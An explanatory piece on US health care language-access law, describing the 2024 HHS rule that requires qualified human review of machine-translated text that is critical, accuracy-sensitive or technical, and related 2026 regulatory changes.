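American law requires human review of some health care translations. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes and applies to organisations that receive federal funding, including most hospitals. According to the National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025), these organisations must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services.

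The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on machine translation in 2024. A qualified human translator must review the output if any of these conditions applies:

- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A Spanish version of an English leaflet on heart attacks would meet at least two of them. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that HHS justified the rule with studies that found error rates too high for health settings. Those studies predate current models, which translate much better, but the duty doesn't depend on a system's error rate. A hospital can't meet it by writing "check your translation carefully" in the prompt or by having a second model review the first. The law firm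 McDermott Will & Emery, in *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, summarises the department's guidance as requiring review "as soon as practicable", which may leave room to use an unreviewed translation in an emergency.

The section's rules, including the clause on machine translation, were in the federal code as of 16 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). HHS has also changed related rules this year. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), published in October, describes a final rule under Title VI, an older civil rights law that also underlies language access. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, or the unequal effects of a practice, to determine discrimination. That could affect how strictly it enforces language access, so a hospital should check the current text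 and get legal advice before changing its review process.

The clause covers only translation. If the same hospital has a model rewrite an English leaflet for ten-year-olds, the clause doesn't require anyone to check the new version, although it could omit the same warning.
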